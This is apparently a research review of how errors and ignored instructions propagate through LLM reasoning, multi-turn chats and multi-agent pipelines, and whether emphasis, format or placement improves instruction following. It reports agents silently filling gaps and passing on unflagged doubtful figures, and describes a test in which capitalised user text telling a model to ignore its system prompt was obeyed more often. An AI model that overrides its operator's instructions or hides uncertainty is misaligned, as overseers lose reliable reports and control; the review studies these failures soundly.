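A reasoning model can also make a mistake partway through its own reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests the effect of such a mistake by changing one step of a correct written solution and letting the model continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in 28% of cases. The model corrected it in 27% and reached the right answer without mentioning it in the other 45%. A simpler scoring rule had put the share of wrong answers at 43%, so these figures also depend on the scoring method.

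### Wrong turns in conversation

In the running-sum task, the model has all the information it needs at every turn. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied what happens when the information arrives gradually. They split complete instructions from six kinds of task, including coding, database queries and maths, into short messages. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs, and a model that answers before seeing the separate message that two melt every 15 minutes will get it wrong.

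In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models, average performance was 39% lower when the instruction was split across several short messages than when the model received it all at once. Rewording explained little of the drop, because models kept 95% of their original performance when the short messages arrived together as a list. A model's good runs, measured by the 90th percentile of its scores on an instruction, were only 16% worse, but the gap between its good and bad runs more than doubled.

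Laban and Hayashi found that models often guessed the missing details, proposed a full solution too soon and then relied on it too heavily. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

The clearest sign that the earlier conversation does harm comes from a smaller test, in which a last message listed everything the user had said. GPT-4o scored 76.6% with this reminder and 59.1% without it, but 90.9% when the same list opened a new conversation. GPT-4o had all the information both times it saw the list, so something in the earlier exchange must have lowered its score by about 14 points.

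*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes that this reflects a basic lack of ability. It argues that the model misunderstands what the user means, and that a second model can recover much of the loss by rewriting vague messages as explicit instructions. Misunderstanding could well explain the first wrong answer, but it less easily explains why GPT-4o did worse with an explicit list when a conversation came before the list.

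Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested the effect of the model's earlier replies. They took finished conversations of this kind, replaced each of those replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages and had the model write its last reply again. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Before this change, even GPT-5.6 Luna, which handled gradual information best, scored about 14 points lower than with the full instruction.

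Removing the replies raised the average score only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, because large changes in both directions partly offset each other. On tasks with a right or wrong result, 303 of 595 failures became successes (51%), and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures (15%). Some of these outcomes would have changed on a plain rerun. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential edits to single replies, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

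They also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. On the 264 conversations in this comparison, the gain was 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones. The gain therefore came almost entirely from replacing the content of the replies rather than from shortening them.

### Errors that don't come from earlier errors

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), an October follow-up to Sinha and colleagues' work, scores parts of each step separately. The model, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, processes 400 records, one per message. For each record it writes a counter, copies a code in capitals and adds two numbers. If the code has appeared before, it must report a duplicate instead. Its replies, including any errors, stay in the context.

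In 20 runs totaling 8,000 steps, the model never got the counter wrong, and its copying and addition mistakes stayed roughly steady. The chance of a first error in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of a run to about 1.1% in the second. The second half introduced repeats of codes last seen 150 or 300 records earlier, and the model also began to report new codes as duplicates. For codes last seen 5 or 40 records earlier, it missed no more duplicates than before.

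The rise in errors remained when Serval counted only steps with no error of any kind before them, so self-conditioning can't be its only cause. The comparison includes only five late errors, and Serval chose it after seeing the data. Still, it shows how a run can get less reliable because the task itself becomes harder, with more codes to remember and longer gaps between them.

The counter also broke when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, failing in all 20 runs. Length is an unlikely cause, because the block made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100, and without it the counter had stayed correct through much longer prompts later in the run. Serval suggests the block may disrupt the layout the model relies on to continue the count, but a further experiment on the form of the block was inconclusive.

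Serval then planted a single error by adding 10 to the counter in one of the model's replies. In all 20 runs, the model counted on from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each later step still added one correctly, so the later counts were wrong only because of the planted error. When a message before each later record stated the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps.

These reminders also worked against the irrelevant text. In runs of 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 when a neutral sentence of the same length as the reminder followed it, and in none with the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. It had no visible effect in 5 of the 15 runs with an error. Another 8 runs recovered for at least five steps, but 4 of them later made errors again.

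### The number of steps itself

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) makes the strongest claim that the number of steps is the cause. It covers nine mostly older models, from Llama-3.2-1B to DeepSeek-V3, and 10,664 runs. In three of its four tasks, the model follows a series of instructions to update account balances, track the value of a variable or edit a short string. In the fourth, it follows a hidden chain of links by calling a tool at every link.

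For the first three tasks, Mittal compared three ways of presenting the same operations. The model received one instruction per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history and a summary of the current state, or all the instructions in a single message. With all three methods, success fell as tasks got longer. Each doubling of the number of operations multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history and 0.50 with the shortened history. A model that succeeds 90% of the time with 2 operations would succeed about 61% of the time with 32 operations if it kept the full history, and 36% with the shortened history.

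The single message did worse than the full history at every length, but its success fell at about the same rate. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because shortening the history changed what the model could read as well as how much. Adding irrelevant text to short tasks would test length without removing anything. Serval's counter stayed correct for 400 dependent steps, so the number of steps can't be enough on its own, and what each step requires must matter too.

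Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and takes this as evidence of a rising hazard rate. Whether the drop supports that conclusion depends on how steps are scored. If a step counts as wrong whenever it uses a wrong value from an earlier step, accuracy falls even at a steady hazard rate. For example, with a 2% chance of a first error at each step and no recovery, an average of 90% of the first ten steps in a 30-step run would be correct, compared with 60% of the last ten. Mittal does report that accuracy didn't recover after an error, which is what would happen if later steps reused wrong values.

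The hidden-chain task gives better evidence that the hazard rate rises. If it were constant, the success rate over 16 links would equal the square of the success rate over 8.

| Model | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links | Prediction for 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |

All three models did worse than predicted, two of them by a wide margin. Each percentage appears to come from only about 15 runs, and the table doesn't show the cause. Self-conditioning could explain the results, but Mittal also found that 21% of all runs had replies the program couldn't read as valid actions, and these became more common in longer tasks.

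### Why a shorter history helps in one study and hurts in another

Mittal warns developers against cutting the history to save money, because doing so made long tasks less reliable. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma3-12B, which performed better when they kept only the most recent turns in its context, and best with the shortest histories.

A possible explanation is that cutting the history helps when it removes errors and hurts when it removes information that later steps need. In the running-sum task, the next step needs only the dictionary, the latest total and a new word, so old turns don't help and may hurt. In Mittal's tasks, later steps can depend on old turns. In one of them, the model tracks several balances and may have to report one that was last mentioned twenty steps earlier.

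| Change to the history | What later steps need from it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Only recent turns kept (Sinha and colleagues) | The latest total | Better |
| Recent turns and a summary kept (Mittal) | In some tasks, values from many steps earlier | Worse |
| Model's replies blanked, tool-calling tasks (Li and colleagues) | Probably little, since the user's messages remain | Better, by 0.22 |
| Model's replies blanked, coding tasks (Li and colleagues) | Possibly the earlier draft of the program | Worse, by 0.13 |
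| Correct count restated (Serval) | The count | Better |

The explanation fits all five rows, but the middle column is partly guesswork, and some of the details fit less well. Sinha and colleagues say that the shorter history let the model carry on for longer, and they define that length by runs without a mistake. Such runs have no errors to remove, so at least part of the gain must come from the shorter context itself. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the effect also depended on the model. Blanking the replies lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average score by 0.15 but raised the other four models' averages on the same tasks.

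Mittal's string-editing task allows a more direct test of whether missing information caused the harm. The model needs only the current string to make the next edit, much as it needs only the latest total in the running-sum task. If missing information was the cause, shortening the history should do little harm in string editing and much more in the tasks with balances and variables. Mittal combines the three tasks when comparing histories but has released the raw data, so anyone could check this.

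A reply's age is a poor guide to whether a program should delete it. When Li and colleagues blanked one reply at a time in conversations that had gone wrong, 32% of the edits helped, 11% hurt and the rest made no difference. How close a reply was to the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on whether removing it helped. For the agent that totals company revenues, a safer approach would be to keep the original figures and restate the latest total at every step. The total would have to come from a reliable source such as a calculator, because the agent would probably carry a wrong one forward, as Qwen3-8B did with its counter.

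## How an error or an ignored instruction passes from one step to the next

In Serval's experiment, Qwen3-8B continued counting from a wrong number because that number was in its own history. When several agents share the work, the agent at a later step may receive only what the previous agent wrote. Whether it repeats or corrects a mistake then depends a good deal on what the previous agent left out.

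### What a hand-off leaves out

A hand-off can lose the source of a claim, the confidence behind it and the instruction that produced it. In the currency example, step two receives the number 500 but not the company's accounts or the instruction to use dollars, so it has nothing to check the number against.

Doubts can disappear in the same way. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) describes this for agents that retrieve documents and then reason about them over several steps. One step gives a low-confidence answer, and the next treats it as established. For example, step one might write that revenue was "probably 500, although the scan is hard to read". If a later step's only job is to subtract, it needs a number, so it takes the 500 and reports a fall of 3.8% without mentioning the doubt.

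Mishra also explains that checks on single steps miss such errors because they typically test whether a step's output follows from its input. If the input is wrong and the step reasons correctly, the false output passes, as the report did with the reviewer in the currency example. The argument doesn't apply to checks against the original documents. It also doesn't show how often errors grow, because Mishra defines a cascade to include only errors that stay the same size or grow from step to step.

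Agents also tend to fill a gap instead of reporting it. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examines 900 agent runs and finds that models often replace a missing item with a plausible alternative. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorts descriptions of failed teamwork between agents into 16 themes. In 78 descriptions, an agent passed on incomplete facts about an object's attributes, and in 64 it stated an unconfirmed, wrong count, which looks the same as a correct one to the agent that receives it.

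### Following a wrong number to the final report

*The Hallucination Snowball* measures how often two detectors find a planted error after each stage of a chain. The chain has four agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. A researcher copies figures from company filings, an analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, a writer turns the results into a text of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the text for contradictions. Only the researcher sees the filings. After the researcher finishes, a program changes two or three figures in its output for each of 140 questions, for a total of 346 errors. It changes amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

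The first detector was GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without seeing the filings. The second was a program that compared the numbers in the text with the correct ones. The last column of the table shows how often the planted figure was still in the text in a separate run, which had no checks and used Gemini 2.5 Flash in all four roles.

| After | GPT-4o finds it | Program finds it | At least one finds it | Figure still present (separate run) |
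|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% | 96.8% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% | 92.2% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% | 60.7% |

Both detectors missed 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) in the final report. They had found nearly all of these at an earlier stage, including 37 only in the researcher's output.

The paper attributes the decline to changes in the error's form. Anyone with the filing can check a cost figure directly. Once the analyst turns it into a growth rate, a checker has to work backwards to the original number. The writer then gives the growth a cause, such as supply problems, and the wrong number becomes part of a convincing explanation. The reviewer finds no contradiction and approves it.

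The last column suggests another explanation, that many of the wrong figures had disappeared. In the run with Gemini, almost four in ten planted figures were missing from the final report, and most of those disappeared at the writer's stage. The paper doesn't say whether it counts these missing figures as errors the detector failed to find. If it does, and if the GPT-4o-mini chain dropped figures at the same rate, GPT-4o found about 74% of the planted figures still present after the first stage and 84% of those still present after the last. On those assumptions, the remaining errors were no harder to find after the last stage than after the first.

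This comparison is rough, because the two runs used different models and GPT-4o could also flag a sentence that relied on a dropped figure. A dropped figure can still cause harm if a growth rate calculated from it stays in the text. The first hand-off also fits the paper's explanation better than the later ones, because the share of figures present fell by less than 5 points while the detection rates fell by 12 and 19 points.

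Stronger models find more errors, but without the filings they still have to judge numbers by whether they seem plausible. Four other models read the researcher's output and detected between 51.4% (Llama-3-70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors. All four did better on altered percentages (71% to 98%) than on altered dollar amounts (49% to 86%), because a wrong dollar amount can still be plausible for a large company. The paper doesn't report how often these models flagged correct numbers, so a high detection rate could partly reflect a tendency to flag too many.

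Because the researchers planted the errors, they know which numbers are wrong and where each one entered the chain. But planted errors may not behave like a model's own. When a program changes one figure, the figures beside it may no longer fit, which gives a reader a clue that a consistent mistake would not. The experiment didn't test errors of less than 15% in amounts, and an ignored instruction may not produce a wrong number at all, as in the currency example, where 500 is the correct figure in euros. A stronger analyst than GPT-4o-mini might also have questioned some of the figures. Most importantly, the later agents had no access to the filings, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well agents repair errors when they can check the source.

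### When later steps can see the question

*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* tested three-step pipelines on multiple-choice questions. A planner picks a letter, an executor answers the same question after seeing that letter, and a critic gives the final answer after seeing both. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled these roles in eight combinations. The paper traced most unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan, which in this setup means only the planner's first answer.

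Each cell in the table shows how often the planner's answer was wrong, then how often the final answer was wrong in the combinations with that planner. The second figure is calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

| Planner | Exam questions (AGIEval) | Logic (LogiQA) | Code (PythonIO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% → 16.0% | 28.6% → 24.0% | 11.0% → 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.4% → 11.0% | 22.0% → 19.1% | 3.9% → 2.4% |
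| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.4% → 7.2% | 15.2% → 16.3% | 0.8% → 1.0% |

(For one combination on LogiQA the paper gives two accuracies. The table uses the lower one.)

Later steps corrected many of GPT-4o's errors, even when GPT-4o filled all three roles. In that case, the error rate on the exam questions fell from about 40% for first answers to 22.8% for final answers. Later steps made almost no difference when Gemini, the strongest of the three models, answered first.

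The paper reports how often each model repaired a wrong answer or broke a right one. These rates appear to be shares of all the exam questions, including those the previous step had answered correctly, because only then do the percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions. The highest repair rate, Claude's 10.01% as executor, would therefore be the share of all questions on which it repaired a wrong answer, not the share of wrong answers it repaired.

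On that reading, the planners gave 377 wrong answers in 2,104 runs. The executors corrected 101 of these and changed 11 right answers to wrong ones, which left 287 wrong. The critics corrected 78 and changed 19 right answers to wrong ones, which left 228 wrong. This matches the number of wrong final answers calculated from the reported accuracies. The executors and critics each corrected about 27% of the wrong answers they received and changed about 1% or less of the right answers to wrong ones.

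The same counts support the claim about the planner, at least for the exam questions, where between 87% and 92% of the wrong final answers trace back to a wrong first answer. However, the paper attributes the error to the planner whenever all three answers are wrong, even if the question is so hard that each model would have missed it alone.

Changing only the planner gives a better idea of its influence. With Gemini in all three roles, 93.5% of the final answers to the exam questions were right. With Claude as planner and Gemini in the other two roles, 90.5% were right. The error rate of Claude's first answers was about 6 points higher than that of Gemini's, and the final error rate was 3 points higher, so about half of the extra errors remained in the final answers. The 3-point difference comes from only eight questions.

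The paper also attributes gains of up to 36 points over simpler chains to a structured hand-off. Most of that gain can't come from the hand-off, because Claude answered 96.1% of the code questions correctly as planner in the structured chain, before any hand-off, compared with 53.5% on its own. The prompt or the way the program read the answers is a more likely cause.

*Hallucination Cascade* gives later agents even more context, since each one receives the original prompt and every earlier answer. The agents can also draw on their training for topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Across 250 chains of three agents, an automatic score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

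What happened to individual claims helps explain how both could fall. The next agent corrected an error in 35.2% of the claims analyzed and weakened an error in another 19.4%. Agents kept 21.3% as they were and made 7.3% worse. They also deleted 11.4% and overcorrected 3.8%, turning true statements into unsupported ones or removing them. An agent can lower the score by saying less, but the answer then loses some true details along with the false ones.

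Part of the improvement probably comes from the order of the models. GPT-5.3's average score in the main runs equals the average for the first position, and Llama-3-70B's equals the average for the third, so each model seems to have kept the same place throughout. The scores might have fallen simply because Llama's answers score lower. In a further test with the order changed, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 and 0.338, compared with 0.417 for a single agent. Later steps therefore seem to help even without a change of model, but only a little over half as much as the main result suggests. The paper mentions runs with planted errors and with five or seven agents but gives no results for them.

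### What records of failed runs show

Researchers can also read the records of real runs and label what went wrong. Cemri and colleagues did this in 2025 and produced MAST, a list of 14 types of failure. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports that they developed the list from 150 runs, on which expert annotators agreed closely, and that their data cover more than 1,600 runs of seven multi-agent systems. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not fix all of these failures.

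One type on the list is disobeying the task specification, which means ignoring an explicit instruction. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts its share at 11.8%, and that of agents ignoring their assigned role at 1.5%. It presents these as rates in its own agents' runs, so they may not match Cemri and colleagues' data. *Maat* (2026) also warns that the percentages differ between versions of MAST. The evidence therefore supports only a rough estimate of a tenth for ignored instructions.

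Even an exact share of failures would not show how often an ignored instruction makes a run fail, because it leaves out the runs in which an agent ignored an instruction and still succeeded. The label also depends on which step the annotator looks at. If step one skips a required currency conversion and the reviewer approves the result, an annotator could reasonably label the error an ignored instruction or a failure to verify.

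Annotators often find it hard to agree on which step caused a failure. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts named the agent and step most responsible for each failure and discussed the cases they were unsure about. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators working separately all chose the same point in 74% of cases. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that wrong runs often finish without any error message, so a run can give few clues about what went wrong. It also found that LLM judges disagreed about the causes.

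*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines 3,211 failed runs in which several agents worked on a problem together. It concludes that failures of repair, verification and agreement mattered more than isolated first errors, whereas the planner study puts more weight on the first mistake. The two conclusions are compatible, because a wrong result requires both a first mistake and later steps that fail to correct it.

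Ignoring an instruction can stop a chain at once. In AgentVerse, one of the systems in *MASLab* (2025), an early step has to list, in a fixed format, the agents to recruit. When the system ran on Qwen-2.5-14B, between 22% and 57% of its failures, depending on the benchmark, were format errors that left it with no final answer. In an example run from *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026), the agent left the required tags out of six of its nine outputs and failed the task, although the first command that the environment rejected would have been valid with its tags.

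### Tests that change the wording and measure the final result

A direct test of prompt sensitivity in a chain would change the wording of a prompt and follow the effects, rather than start from an error as the evidence so far does. Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where an agent reads a goal such as "put a book in sidetable" and discovers what is in the house by moving around and opening things. They reworded 226 goals in 29 ways each and left everything else the same.

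Every model completed fewer tasks when the goals were reworded, with relative losses of 21% to 52%. The completion rate fell from 80.7% to 63.8% for the largest model, Mistral-Small-3-24B, and from 95.8% to 61.8% for GiGPO-7B, a small model trained on the original wording.

Synonyms for objects did most of the harm, while changing the verb or adding a phrase like "I want" made little difference. When "book" became "novel" and "sidetable" became "end table", the 7-billion-parameter models trained on the original wording typically completed fewer than 20% of the tasks. These models could usually interpret the new words, matching nearly 80% of them to the right label in a full list. But when an object was visible during the task, they took it in only 20% to 56% of the steps, compared with over 90% under its original name.

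Kim and colleagues suggest that the agents can't tell whether there is a better match they haven't seen yet. An agent looking for a novel sees a book and keeps searching in case there is a novel in the next drawer. When a program replaced the unfamiliar names with labels the agent had already seen, success on the synonym tasks rose by 17.5 to 49.1 points, which is good evidence that the names were the problem.

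The overall losses depend on the mix of rewordings, some of which only loosely keep the original meaning. For example, a novel is only one kind of book, and "the sidetable is currently missing a book" is a hint that the agent has to interpret. The agent also reads the goal at every step, so the new wording can cause errors at any point in the run. The experiment shows that wording can change the final result, but it doesn't isolate errors that pass from one step to the next.

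Rewording a request can also cause errors in the software around the model. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a program tracks which steps an agent has completed and gives it a list of what is left to do. When another model reworded the requests, the program sometimes treated a new request as one the agent had already completed. The agent followed the program's record, skipped the step and failed the task. The agent interpreted the same request correctly when it read the full transcript, so the misreading happened at the hand-off.

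*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an input is wrong or incomplete. The researchers took 25 tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, and 25 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks that involve several software applications. For each task, they altered the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work or the description of a tool by removing something necessary, adding something irrelevant or introducing an error.

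All ten models did worse on both benchmarks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Losses on APEX-Agents ranged from 2.5% for Kimi-K3 to 46.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did by far the most harm. The agent could then succeed only if it asked for what was missing.

Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed after a change but had succeeded without it. In 13 of them, the agent accepted a wrong value and carried it into its later reasoning and final output. In 27, it never said that anything might be wrong. These figures don't measure how often agents notice a bad input, because the researchers selected only failed runs. They also ran each version of a task only once, so a few of the 30 may have failed by chance.

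In a smaller comparison with the model Hunyuan-3-High, the errors that caused no visible failure did the most harm. Making a tool's description false lowered success by 21 points, while adding a tool that didn't exist or removing a real one lowered it by about 5. A call to a missing tool fails visibly, but a tool with a false description still works, so the agent has no reason to doubt the description. The groups contained only 19 to 23 cases each and covered different tasks.

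None of these experiments changes the wording of one step's prompt in a chain of separate agents and measures the effect on the final result. The claim that a small wording change at one step can spoil the final result therefore rests mostly on combining separate findings.

Judging by the human ratings in Hua and colleagues' study, swapping one template for another changes the correctness of 5% to 15% of answers. Suppose a rewording changes 10%, half of them for the worse. If two later roles each repair 27% of the wrong answers they receive, as in the planner study, about 2.7% of the final answers will be newly wrong ($0.05 \times 0.73^2$). If later agents can't see the source and 61% of the errors stay in the text, as in the run with Gemini, about 3% will be. These estimates are rough because the numbers come from different models and tasks, and errors due to wording may be easier or harder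 to repair than others.

Measuring the effect directly would not be difficult. A researcher could save the outputs from repeated runs of step one under each version of the prompt, then run the later steps several times from each saved output. This would show how often the wording changes what step one passes on and, separately, how often that change reaches the final report, which a single score combines. In a longer version, each agent could restate the task for the next, as in the game of telephone, to show whether an instruction is lost gradually or at a single hand-off.

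### When chains amplify errors and when they absorb them

An error may grow along the chain even if later agents make no mistakes of their own, because one wrong figure leads to further false statements, and each makes the others look more credible. But the error may also be corrected or dropped, since every later step is another chance to get the answer right. An agent may solve the problem again, detect a conflict with other information it has, or leave the error out.

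| Study | What later steps could read | What happened to errors |
|---|---|---|
| *The Hallucination Snowball* | Only the previous agent's text | 61% of planted figures remained in the final text in the unchecked run |
| Planner, executor and critic | The question and all earlier answers | Each later role repaired about 27% of wrong answers |
| *Hallucination Cascade* | The prompt and all earlier answers | Agents corrected or weakened 55% of claims at each hand-off |

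The rows use different measures, but they suggest that later steps are more likely to repair a mistake when they can see the original task. Repair probably also depends on the kind of work. An agent answering a quiz question can ignore the previous answer and start again, but one writing up another agent's figures has to work from them. Ordinary business chains, in which each step transforms the output of the last, are therefore more vulnerable to earlier mistakes than the quiz results suggest.

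Adding steps can also do harm when the first one is already reliable. If a later role repairs a share $r$ of wrong answers and breaks a share $b$ of right ones, it lowers the error rate only when the share of wrong answers it receives is above

$$\frac{b}{r+b}$$

With $r$ at 27% and $b$ at 1%, that threshold is about 3.6%. This fits the results on the code questions, where only 0.8% of Gemini's first answers were wrong and the later steps made the results slightly worse, but not those on LogiQA, where 15.2% of its first answers were wrong and the later steps still didn't help. The questions the strongest model gets wrong are probably hard for the others too, so $r$ is lower than average for those errors.

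## Whether emphasis, repetition and placement make models follow instructions

When a model ignores an instruction, the easiest fix to try is presenting it differently. A developer whose agent skipped a currency conversion might write "IMPORTANT: CONVERT ALL AMOUNTS TO US DOLLARS", put the sentence in bold under its own heading, move it to the end of the prompt or repeat it. Developers often make several of these edits at once and then can't tell which one helped. Capitals change only how the sentence looks, while "IMPORTANT" adds a claim about priority, and repeating the instruction at the end puts it closer to the answer.

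### The case for emphasis and the case against it

The argument for emphasis starts with a claim by Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, that models often give too little attention to instructions, especially in long contexts. They also argue that users have no simple way to stress part of a prompt except by changing its wording or structure. Models may have learned to treat capitals and headings as emphasis, because people use them that way in the text models are trained on. Small typographic changes can affect attention, as the choice of separator did in Su and colleagues' lookup task.

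McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, cites Anthropic's guidance to put instructions at the end of a long prompt and a practitioner's advice to keep an agent's instruction file under about 300 lines. He adds that nobody had tested such advice by changing one feature at a time.

Emphasis can't fix a problem that has another cause, such as the program dropping the message that contained the rule. If a developer capitalises every rule, none of them stands out. Emphasis might also make a model apply a rule where it isn't needed. A model that already converts currencies reliably might respond to a capitalised rule by "converting" figures that were in dollars to begin with.

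### Capitals

The undated blog post *Does SHOUTING at LLMs help?*, which names models from 2024 and 2025 such as o3-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro, reports a small test of writing requests in capitals. The system prompt told each model to reply only with the number 42. The user then asked the model to ignore that and give today's date, in ordinary type or in capitals. Models that usually followed the system prompt followed the user's request instead about 2% to 3% more often when it was in capitals. Weaker models mostly ignored the system prompt in either case.

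The test had ten trials per model, so one model's score can only move in steps of 10 points, and the 2% to 3% is presumably an average over several models. The author calls the data weak. Reliably detecting a rise from 90% to 92.5% would take about 2,000 runs of each version. The author still plans to use capitals, because they help the author think and help human readers see what matters.

The capitals were in a request to break the standing instruction, so if the effect is real, they made the models less likely to follow the system prompt. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to make an agent more obedient. An agent also reads documents and web pages, and capitals in those could have the same effect.

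### Markdown, tables and plain text

Many developers write their prompts in markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold type. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested whether it helps models follow instructions. The models had to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Every set included the same five rules, among them an exact first word, an exact closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or banned particular words. Eliav wrote the same rules as markdown, plain text, prose or a table, and put them in either the system prompt or the user's message. Each combination had 20 trials, and a program checked every rule.

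The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule, averaged over formats and positions.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

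With 80 rules, four of the 800 essays were perfect, and with 120 or more, none were. Eliav emphasises that this happened in every format, but so few essays were perfect that counting them can't show whether one format works better than another. A model that followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would write a perfect essay less than 2% of the time. The share of individual rules that the models followed is a fairer way to compare formats.

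On that measure, no model did reliably better with markdown than with plain text. For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference was never more than 1.2 percentage points in either direction. Gemini 3.5 Flash did 5.1 points better with markdown at 80 rules but 1.7 points worse at 120. Only Qwen 35B showed a clear trend. It did better with plain text, by 2.4 points at 80 rules and 4.8 at 160.

Writing the rules as prose or tables caused a more serious failure, but only in Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 40 rules, its compliance was 18.1 points lower in prose than in plain text, while the other four models' compliance differed by less than a point between the two formats. Eliav read the failed replies and found that many contained no essay, only the end of what looked like the model's private check of the rules. In an agent chain, the next step would have received that fragment as input.

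These results are evidence against markdown as a general remedy, but they don't test the effect of emphasizing a single rule, because every rule in the list had the same markup. The preprint also has a single author and has not been peer reviewed.

Format mattered more in Eliav's second experiment, where models looked up facts in long documents about an invented world. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every format gave nearly perfect results. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38% of the questions correctly from plain text and between 82% and 87% from the other formats. But at 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, answering 87% correctly compared with 67% for markdown. Three quarters of its errors with markdown were refusals citing insufficient information, which a later step could at least detect as failures. The figures come from 20 questions asked three times each,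 so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. To choose a format for a long document, developers would have to test the model that will read it.

### Where the instruction goes

In Eliav's first experiment, position mattered about as much as format, but its effect differed between models. The table shows how moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the start of the user's message changed the share of rules followed.

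| Model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 |

Eliav reports that the four numerical differences are statistically clear. But the calculation appears to treat every rule check as independent, even though one garbled essay can fail many rules at once. Each position had only 80 essays at this length, so the smaller differences may be noise.

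McMillan studied how an instruction's position within a file affects whether coding agents follow it. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code read a file of project rules when they start work, and developers expect them to follow those rules throughout. He told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly because an internal audit system required it. The comment never appeared without the instruction, so its presence was an easy measure of compliance. A program checked about 16,000 functions from 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

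He varied four features of the file:

| Feature | Versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | No detectable effect; evidence favours none |
| Position of the rule | Five places, from line 2 to line 250 | No detectable effect |
| Number of files | One, two, or two plus files for subfolders | No detectable effect |
| A contradicting rule in another file | Absent or present | No detectable effect; evidence favours none |

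For length and contradiction, the data were at least ten times more probable if the feature had no effect than if it had one. McMillan simply found no clear difference for position or number of files. His simulations suggested that the design would almost always detect a position effect of ten points, so a large one is unlikely in files like these.

But the agent reads the whole file at the start of a session, so even line 250 comes before most of its work. Moving a rule within the file hardly changes its distance from the code the agent writes an hour later. The study therefore provides little evidence about moving an instruction to the end of the whole context.

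Compliance fell during the sessions, with the odds of including the comment dropping by about 5.6% on average for each additional function. At a steady rate of decline, an agent that began at 90% compliance would be at about 80% by its fifteenth function. But much of the drop came within the first few functions, and its shape depended on the task. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis. Either the growing distance from the rule or self-conditioning could explain it.

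The task affected compliance more than any feature of the file did. Compliance differed by 26 points between redesigning a sidebar and building a new analytics page, although both tasks involved a similar number of functions. A developer who tests an instruction on one kind of task may therefore misjudge how well a model will follow it on another.

### Telling the model which instruction wins

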